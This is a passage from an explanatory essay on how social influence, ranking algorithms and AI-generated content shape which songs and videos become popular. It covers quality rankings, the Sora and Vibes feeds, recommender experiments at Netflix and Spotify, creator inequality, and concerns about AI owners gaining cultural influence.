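where aᵢ is a song's popularity (its downloads plus any head start from its appeal), qᵢ is its quality, and λ is the download rate that the order achieves. A popular song of above-average quality goes first, and a popular song of below-average quality goes last. An excellent song with one download lands somewhere in between, because moving it up would hardly change what the next visitor does. A performance ranking therefore gets more downloads today, while a quality ranking does more to help an unknown song catch up.

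### Why a quality ranking converges on the best work

Pascal Van Hentenryck, Andrés Abeliuk and colleagues prove the general result in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*. If r is 1 and the site always ranks by quality, the best work's market share tends to 100% with probability one. They also prove that the expected number of downloads per visitor never falls over time, so showing people what others chose benefits the market as a whole.

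A short calculation shows why. Let wᵢ be the chance that the next visitor tries song i, so that the chance of a download is Q = Σ wᵢqᵢ. Each download makes its song more likely to be the next visitor's choice, which moves Q towards that song's quality. If vᵢ is the visibility of the song's position and S = Σ vⱼaⱼ, the average change in Q is

Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − Q) · qᵢvᵢ/(S + vᵢ).

Songs better than Q raise it and songs worse than Q lower it, and these effects would cancel exactly without the last factor. A quality ranking gives better songs better positions, so the last factor is larger for the songs that raise Q, and Q rises on average. With a popularity ranking, a mediocre song at the top can have a larger factor than a better song below it, so Q can fall.

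In the extreme case of r = 1, one song takes the whole market. If r were 0.5 in the example above, "Harbour" would settle at 2.4² = 5.8 times the downloads of "Lanterns", or 85% of the total. A quality ranking still helps when feedback is this weak. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* reports simulations in which markets with a quality ranking outperformed those with a popularity ranking, and social influence made the market more efficient.

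Real visitors may try a second song if they don't like the first. *Trial-Offer Markets with Continuation* (2016) models this behavior and finds that, under fairly general conditions, a quality ranking still leads to the same long-run result. In simulations, the option to continue helped the popularity ranking more than the quality and performance rankings, unless people's willingness to continue depended too strongly on quality.

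The simplest version of this model shows where the extra help comes from. Suppose everyone who doesn't download a song has a 50% chance of trying again. If Q is the chance of a download on one attempt, the chance over a whole visit is

Q / (1 − 0.5(1 − Q)).

This raises the rate from 50% to 67% with a poor ranking and from 60% to 75% with a good one. The good ranking's relative advantage falls from 20% to 12.5%, because many people who start with the wrong song now find another. This fits the experiment with ten songs and plenty of time, where popularity signals had no significant effect on what people chose.

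Abeliuk and colleagues also tested the idea on real readers in a small market of science stories. Highlighting the stories with the highest estimated quality, rather than the most popular ones, made outcomes more predictable and brought popularity closer to quality. The test matters because a mathematical model could easily leave out whatever makes real markets unpredictable.

Watts's doubts about prediction therefore apply mainly to those who can't change the ranking, such as a record label or someone who owns a content generator but no feed. The owner of a feed can choose a ranking that makes the market easier to predict.

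### What the theorems take for granted

A quality ranking requires the platform to know each work's quality. It can estimate this from the share of listeners who save a song after trying it, but this takes many listeners. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between save rates of 60% and 50%, the platform needs about 390 listeners per song. If the rates are 5.5% and 5%, it needs about 31,000. Testing 90,000 new songs a day with 390 listeners each would take 35 million trial listens a day.

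When songs are almost equally good, the ranking also magnifies small measurement errors. Suppose 50.1% of listeners would save "Harbour" and 50.0% would save "Lanterns", but the app mistakenly rates "Lanterns" higher. "Lanterns" then gets the top position, which matters far more than a tenth of a percentage point, and if r is 1 it eventually takes the whole market. Luck now comes from the app's measurements instead of from the first few listeners. The app loses only one save in every thousand listens, so it has little reason to fix the mistake, even though the mistake determines which musician gets the hit.

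The measurements of song quality can also be biased. If visible counts themselves make listeners like songs more, as they may have done among the older participants in the repeat of the Music Lab experiment, a platform will overestimate the quality of songs that are already popular.

The theorems also assume that one ranking suits everyone. Suppose half of the app's users are teenagers and half are parents. One song pleases 80% of the teenagers and 20% of the parents, another does the reverse, and a third pleases 55% of each group. The third song has the highest average quality, so a single quality ranking converges on it and pleases 55% of users. Separate rankings for the two groups would please 80%, but neither winner would be a hit with everyone. "Life's Mystery" did much better with older listeners than with teenagers, which suggests that such differences are real.

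New works also keep arriving in a feed, whereas the proof describes the eventual outcome in a market with a fixed list. A better video may arrive before the previous best has had time to win. The platform has no measure of a new work's quality, so it has to give up some good positions to test it. More testing finds more of the good works but also shows users more bad ones, and this trade-off gets harder when works are cheap to generate.

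Finally, the theorems assume that the platform wants people to download the songs they like best. Suppose an outside musician made "Harbour" and the app's own generator made "Lanterns". Each download brings in a dollar, but the app pays the musician 60 cents for each download of "Harbour". If every visitor tries "Harbour", 1,000 visitors produce 600 downloads, and the app keeps $240. If every visitor tries "Lanterns", the app gets only 500 downloads but keeps $500, less the cost of making the song. The app would earn more by promoting the worse song, at least until disappointed users left.

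### Companies that own both the generator and the feed

Several companies are now in this position. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026), a piece of investor research, notes that ByteDance, Google and Kuaishou each have a leading video generator and a huge video platform. Their platforms supply them with new videos to train on and records of how viewers responded. OpenAI had no such platform and had to make deals with companies like Shutterstock and Disney. A company can have this data without training on engagement, and the clearest example of training on engagement is still Kuaishou's advertising system, whose gains were small.

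Owning the feed also lets a company create large view counts. Meta had 3.6 billion daily users across its apps in the second quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), though that total includes the messaging app WhatsApp and so overstates the audience of Meta's feeds. Showing one video to 1% of those users would give it 36 million viewers. In a feed that plays videos automatically, a view count partly measures the platform's decisions about what to show. A platform can therefore make a video a hit by view count whenever it chooses, but it can't make people finish the video, share it or look for more.

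OpenAI and Meta each launched a feed made entirely of AI-generated video, within a week of each other. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced a new video model on September 30, 2025, and an app called Sora, where people could make short videos with sound and watch other people's. In March 2026, OpenAI decided to close the app, and it has been unavailable since April 26.

OpenAI's closure of Sora doesn't necessarily mean that people didn't want AI videos. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the closure to the amount of computing power Sora used, although its headline suggests that OpenAI closed Sora because such apps are too hard to put down. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* similarly describes the closure as part of a cull of "side projects" that needed many servers, and notes that xAI and Google carried on with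 their own video models. Both companies have access to a large feed, xAI through X and Google through YouTube.

The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sora cost about $1 million a day and that its users fell from about one million to 500,000. With 500,000 users, the cost was $2 per user per day. Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $60.8 billion, or about 19 cents a day per daily user. Even if Sora had earned as much per user from advertising as Meta, it would have cost about ten times what it earned.

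Sora's closure is therefore weak evidence about the appeal of its videos. A company closes a product when the product loses money, or when the same computers could earn more elsewhere. The Decoder reports that OpenAI wanted the computing power for coding and business products, where it faced growing competition from Anthropic. OpenAI also had copyright problems and worried that low-quality engagement videos would damage its brand. Sora's high cost was also partly due to how people used it. Every user could order new videos, and each one cost money to generate whether or not anyone else watched it. A feed that makes one video and shows it to a million people spreads that cost over all of them.

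The fall in users is better evidence. Downloads of Sora fell from over three million in November 2025 to about 1.1 million in February 2026, according to figures from the analytics company Appfigures reported by IBTimes UK. Downloads count new users, so they usually drop after a big launch, but the halving of the user base suggests that many people tried the app and didn't stay.

Even so, people may leave an app without disliking the videos. Sacra argues that people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, and that the videos went viral there rather than on Sora. People can see the funniest Sora clips without the Sora app if others repost them. Friends, familiar creators and years of viewing history also keep people on the older platforms, and a new app has none of these.

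Meta's feed, Vibes, had a much easier start. It opened on September 25, 2025, in the Meta AI app. The feed allows only AI-generated videos, and users can remix one another's. Dorn (2025), in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, asked whether TikTok's model could work when "nearly everyone involved is a bot".

In November 2025, Vibes had about 2 million daily users, according to internal data that Business Insider obtained. Molla, writing for Sherwood News, compares this with about 673,000 for Sora in the same month, an outside estimate by Similarweb, and with 150 million for Threads, another app that Meta promotes through Facebook and Instagram. Meta then had 3.5 billion daily users, so fewer than one in 1,700 used Vibes on a given day. Vibes and Sora were only about two months old, so use of Vibes may have changed a lot since.

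Reports disagree about whether use of Vibes was growing at the time. *Internal documents show how many people are using Meta's Vibes AI feed* puts growth at about 1% a week, while Social Media Today says use had declined slightly. Social Media Today also compares the 2 million daily users with the some 30 million people who used the Meta AI app in October, and concludes that most of those 30 million weren't coming back often. But people also open the app to use its chatbot, so this comparison may make Vibes look less successful than it was.

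Some of the early growth may not have come from the videos. Tom's Guide's *Meta AI’s mobile app just crossed 2 million daily users* notes that use of the app rose as soon as Vibes launched, but promotion inside Facebook and Instagram might also have contributed. Meta later reported that the amount of content people generated in the app had tripled in a year by the end of 2025. Social Media Today attributes part of this increase to people trying out Vibes, but the figure doesn't measure how much they watched other people's videos.

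Vibes is still a useful test of what control can do. Meta owned the generator, the ranking and the surrounding apps, and it could advertise Vibes to billions of people at little cost. That was enough for Vibes to beat Sora on daily users, but the all-AI feed remained far less popular than Meta's other apps. A platform can promote a video within a feed much more easily than it can persuade people to open a different one.

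However, Meta could show people generated videos without getting them to open a different page. In July 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* presented new generators, and the image model can draw on Instagram for social context. Zuckerberg's remarks to investors suggest that Meta will add generated videos to Instagram's main feed. Each would then compete with videos from friends and creators, and viewers would only have to decide whether to keep watching. Kapwing's test of TikTok suggests that such videos can already make up a large share of an ordinary feed.

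## Where attention concentrates

If Meta fills Instagram's main feed with generated videos, attention could become more concentrated without any of those videos becoming a hit. Attention can concentrate on a few works, on the people or companies that own works, or on platforms. In the three imaginary music markets below, how concentrated attention is depends on which of these we measure.

| Market | Largest song's share | Largest owner's share | Largest app's share |
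| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten musicians with one song each, one of them a huge hit, on two equal apps | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| One company with 1,000 equally popular songs, on ten equal apps | 0.1% | 100% | 10% |
| 1,000 musicians with one equally popular song each, on one app | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

How concentrated attention looks also depends on the period measured. If one song takes 90% of plays every month, but each month's song is by a different musician, none of those musicians gets much more than 7.5% of the year's plays.

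### Owning half of the works

Suppose that 100 hits fall at random among 10,000 works. Someone who made one of the works has a 1% chance of a hit. Someone who owns 100 works gets one hit on average, but has a 37% chance of getting none. Someone who owns 5,000 works gets 50 hits on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, and has only about a 0.1% chance of getting fewer than 35.

An owner with a fraction s of the works gets 100 × s hits on average, with a standard deviation of about 10√(s(1 − s)). Nobody in this market can predict a hit, including the large owner. Chance limits control over whether a single work succeeds, but it hardly affects the income of someone who owns half of the works.

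Real hits differ greatly in size, which makes the owner's income less certain. If hit i takes a share hᵢ of all the attention that goes to hits, the owner's share still averages s, but its standard deviation is

√(s(1 − s)H), where H = Σ hᵢ².

H is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), a common measure of concentration. It is 1 when one work gets all the attention and 1/n when n works get equal shares. With 100 equal hits, H is 0.01, and the owner of half the works gets 50% of the attention, give or take 5 percentage points. If one hit gets 30% and the other 99 split the rest evenly, H is about 0.095, and the margin grows to 15 points. If luck is independent from year to year, the owner's average over ten years would again be within about 5 points of 50%.

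This assumes that the owner's works are as likely to succeed as anyone else's. If each of them is only a tenth as likely as other works to become a hit, the owner of half the works gets about 9 of the 100 hits. If each is twice as likely, the owner gets about 67. Mass-produced AI works may well be less likely to succeed than other works, as their small share of streams on Deezer suggests.

The app that carries all 10,000 works depends even less on luck, because it earns its cut whoever makes the hits.

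### More variety for each person, less in total

Researchers long disagreed about whether recommenders would lead people to obscure works or make popular works more popular. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) used mathematical models and simulations to show that both views could be partly right, because each person's choices can become more varied while total sales become more concentrated.

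Suppose ten people each listen only to a different local band, so each band has 10% of the plays. An app then recommends "Lanterns" to all ten, and they start splitting their time equally between "Lanterns" and their local band. Each person now hears two acts instead of one, but "Lanterns" has 50% of the plays, each local band has 5%, and the HHI has risen from 0.10 to 0.275.

Fleder and Hosanagar studied collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought". It learns from past purchases, so it can't easily recommend anything that few people have bought.

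*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2017) reports an experiment that tested this method on the Canadian website of a large retailer. The experiment covered 1,138,238 visitors and 82,290 products over two weeks in August 2013. About a tenth of the visitors saw recommendations based on what other customers had bought, another tenth saw recommendations based on what others had viewed, and the rest saw none.

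Both methods concentrated views and purchases. With purchase-based recommendations, the five most popular product subcategories made up 14.5% of purchases, compared with 10.0% without recommendations. Buyers also bought about 5% more items each. Obscure products sold more but lost market share, because popular products gained more.

The evidence that individuals' choices became more varied is weaker. Variety per person rose significantly for films but not in most other categories. Most buyers bought only one item in the two weeks, which leaves little variety to measure. The overlap in purchases is a clearer sign that customers explored more, although similar customers explored similar products. Each of the top five subcategories shared buyers with an average of about 36 others without recommendations and about 52 with purchase-based recommendations.

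### When better recommendations spread attention

Recommenders have improved a great deal since 2013, and a recent experiment at Netflix found that further improvement made viewing less concentrated. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analyzed a test on 8.56 million subscribers that ran for 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement that Netflix made during the test. (All of the researchers worked for Netflix.)

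The improvements lowered the HHI by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Attention moved away from the most popular 5% of titles and mostly towards the middle 45%, with little change for the bottom half. Viewing hours also rose by 0.37%, so Netflix didn't increase variety by recommending titles that people didn't want to watch.

Plays became slightly less concentrated, as if they had been spread evenly over 506 titles instead of 500. But this was the effect of only two months of routine work.

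The result doesn't contradict Lee and Hosanagar's, because they compared a simple recommender with no recommender, whereas Netflix compared a good recommender with a slightly better one.

Aridor and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which the recommender falls back on a very popular title whenever it can't predict what a viewer would like best. Suppose that, out of 100 viewers, 50 would most enjoy a superstar title, 40 a moderately popular one and 10 an obscure one. If the recommender correctly identifies half of the 40 and a tenth of the 10, it recommends moderately popular titles to 20 viewers, an obscure one to 1 and superstar titles to the other 79. If it improves and identifies 60% of the 40 and 12% of the 10, it recommends moderately popular titles to 24 viewers and superstar titles to about 75. Obscure titles barely gain, because few viewers like them best and there is too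 little data to find those viewers.

Cruder recommenders suggest popular titles more often. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a model to the viewing of two million American Netflix subscribers. They estimate that engagement would fall by 4% if Netflix returned to the method it used ten years earlier, and by 12% if it simply recommended popular titles. Both changes would also make total viewing less diverse.

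An experiment on Spotify by David Holtz and colleagues found the opposite of Fleder and Hosanagar's pattern. Personalized recommendations spread total listening more widely than non-personalized ones did, but, as Epstein and colleagues note, each person's listening became less varied. The app in the earlier example would have had the same effect if it had first recommended "Lanterns" to everyone, then learned which local band each person preferred and recommended that instead.

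Personalization therefore spreads attention when people's tastes differ, the recommender has enough data to distinguish those tastes, and the alternative is to show everyone the same popular works. It can concentrate attention when the recommender has little data or when people want the same thing. Aridor and colleagues cite a similar finding by Tucker and Zhang that popularity counts help popular products when tastes are alike but can help niche products when tastes differ.

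A newly generated song starts with no listening data, so it is in the same position as Netflix's obscure titles. A platform can partly make up for the missing data by comparing the content of works, as Kuaishou does with its codes. Lee and Hosanagar cite earlier research in which content-based recommenders made total sales more diverse.

Music recommendations can still be spread very unequally across songs. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.87 for a Deezer model applied to Spotify playlists. The model recommended common songs more often than their frequency in the playlists would suggest, and it left out many rare songs entirely.

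Viewing on Netflix became less concentrated across titles, so the owners of superstar titles lost a little attention. The platform's own position grew stronger, as subscribers watched more and the share of first plays in a session that came from recommendations rose by 0.5%. According to Aridor and colleagues, recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, though that figure goes back to a 2015 paper and may be out of date. Total viewing came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026.

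### Unequal creators and repeated videos

Attention can also become more concentrated among creators. Strauss and colleagues compared creators' Patreon earnings in 2018, 2021 and 2024, grouped by the platform where each creator had an audience. Earnings were most unequal among those on YouTube and Instagram. In their formula, the fraction of top creators who earn more than x is proportional to x^(1−α), so a lower α means more inequality. For Instagram, α fell from about 2.1 in 2021 to 1.84 in 2024. Among creators above a given high income, the fraction earning at least ten times that income therefore rose from about 8% to 14%.

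Instagram came to rely more on recommendations and less on the accounts people follow, which may have caused the increase. But the kinds of creators joining Patreon may also have changed over these years. Strauss and colleagues had to estimate many missing incomes, especially those of large earners.

AI search engines may increase inequality among creators because they replace a long list of results with one answer and a few citations. *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search* (2026) reports that, on questions about blockchain-based services, these engines favoured already prominent creators more than chance would explain. The audit measured who received citations, but not whether anyone clicked on them.

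AI tools could also make creators' incomes more equal. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) describes a simulated platform where viewers send creators gifts. Giving creators an AI planning tool raised gift revenue by 3.6% and lowered its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, from 0.624 to 0.584. Views depended mainly on the platform's recommendations and promotion, so the tool helped creators earn more from the attention they already had. Nobody has shown that real creators would benefit in the same way.

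AI-made posts can cover a narrow range of subjects, even when their makers could generate almost anything. *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition* (Chowdhury and Chang, 2026) collected 2,021 Instagram posts that combined football with anime and together had about 490 million views. The researchers checked 100 of the videos at random, and all were AI-generated.

Three anime franchises, *Blue Lock*, *Naruto* and *One Piece*, accounted for 60.1% of the franchise mentions in captions. Among the 18 players the researchers identified, Kylian Mbappé appeared in 305 videos and Bruno Fernandes in three. But the most common subjects didn't always get the most views per video. Lionel Messi had the most total views, while Vozinha and Rayan Cherki, who appeared in far fewer videos, had some of the highest averages. A subject can lead in total views simply because many people make videos about it.

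Of the 1,548 videos that Chowdhury and Chang could compare, 772 shared material with at least one other. These formed 124 groups, so counting each group once leaves about 900 distinct items. The videos' makers therefore had fewer independent chances of a hit than the number of videos suggests.

The first post of any material did far better than later ones. After adjusting for followers and time online, the second post typically got 29% of the first one's views, and later posts got 14%. For likes, the figures were 11% and 4%. Viewers may have tired of the material, or Instagram may have favoured what it took to be the original, as it said in 2024 it would. Later posters may also differ from earlier ones in other ways, so the drop doesn't prove that reposting itself reduces views.

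On TikTok, specialized accounts post most of the AI content that people find through search. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling et al., 2025) examined the top 30 results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-generated imagery, and accounts dedicated to automated production had posted over 80% of those. The study's figures don't show how many owners the accounts had, since one person can run several.

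The market for video generators is more clearly concentrated. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) combined their own measurements of two services with output figures from six others. xAI's Grok Imagine made about 3.8 billion of the roughly 6.2 billion videos a year in their total, or 61%. These figures count videos made rather than watched, and other companies don't publish theirs. Users usually choose what to make, but a generator's owner decides what it refuses to make and what its output looks like by default. Those decisions affect millions of users at once.

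### From attention to influence

A company that owns much of what people watch might gain more than money. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) give the broadest version of this worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that culture has stayed roughly compatible with human interests because it needed people to create it and pass it on. Ideas that badly harmed their followers tended to disappear with the communities that held them. If AI systems create, select and spread culture, harmful ideas could survive without much human support. AI could also find content that exploits psychological weaknesses, and do so faster than societies learn to resist it.

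Kulveit and colleagues expect such changes to spread from culture to government. They cite the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence state policy and public attitudes. They also warn that a state that controls culture to protect people from AI gains power over what its citizens understand about the world.

They conclude that people in general could lose influence, even if nobody plans it. The claim that a few AI owners would gain lasting influence requires more, because an owner would have to hold a large share of attention, use it to push consistently in one direction, change what people think or do, and keep this position for years.

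Unpredictable hits make it hard to control a culture through one song, but not through half of all songs. Someone who owns 5,000 of the 10,000 songs can't choose which become hits, but can choose what all 5,000 have in common. If they all flatter the same politician, about 50 of the 100 hits will do so. Even if the flattery makes each song 20% less likely to succeed, about 44 will.

A platform can favour one political side without producing any content itself, and perhaps without intending to. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on about two million Twitter users that compared the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. The algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no sign that it amplified extreme groups.

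*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) summarizes experiments in which researchers switched consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. The switch substantially changed what the users saw but had little effect on their attitudes. This is good evidence that changing a feed doesn't persuade people quickly or easily. But these users still lived among friends, journalists and politicians whose own feeds hadn't changed, so the experiments don't show what would happen if a feed favoured one side for everyone over ten years, or if politicians adapted to it.

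Influence over who gets heard may also matter even if nobody changes their mind. *Democracy Needs Reach* (2026) applies the philosopher John Rawls's idea of fair equality of opportunity to social media. On this view, speakers whom audiences would equally want to hear should have equal chances of reaching them. A platform violates this principle if it gives its own works better positions, even if none of them becomes a hit. Early luck doesn't necessarily violate it, because everyone may have the same chance of being lucky.

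Audiences can resist AI-generated content, and some platforms help them. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), Pinterest has introduced filters for it, and TikTok is expanding its automatic labels. But Facebook's vice president of product, Jagjit Chawla, has said that his company treats slop the same way as human-made content. Facebook users who want less slop therefore have to avoid liking or sharing it, which is hard if they don't recognize it. Stanusch and colleagues found labels on only about half of the AI content in TikTok's search results.

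Content may also persist even if people dislike it. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* cites research by Milli and colleagues, who found that Twitter's algorithm showed people more emotional posts and more attacks on opposing groups, although users didn't necessarily prefer such posts.

Rival platforms offer better protection, as long as people can switch. Users can leave a feed that fills with propaganda, and owners with different politics may offset one another's influence. However, *Dream machine* (2026) argues that attention is finite, so the platforms that reach audiences first and retain them best will leave less for latecomers. The history of Sora and Vibes fits this argument fairly well, since neither drew many people away from older feeds. It also means a newcomer can't easily buy influence by launching its own feed.

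If real audiences split into groups with their own local fashions, as in the experiment with hybrid animals, no single song or slogan can win them all. But one company can still supply each group with its own version, and critics who see only one version may not notice what the versions have in common.

Finally, lasting influence requires a lasting lead. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption. Energy could be one obstacle for AI video. Coignion and colleagues estimate that video generation will use about 0.7 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026. This would rise to about 54 terawatt-hours in 2030 in their main scenario, where the number of videos grows about thirteenfold and the videos get longer and sharper. High costs could stop AI content from taking over feeds, but they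 would also favour the few companies that can afford to make it.
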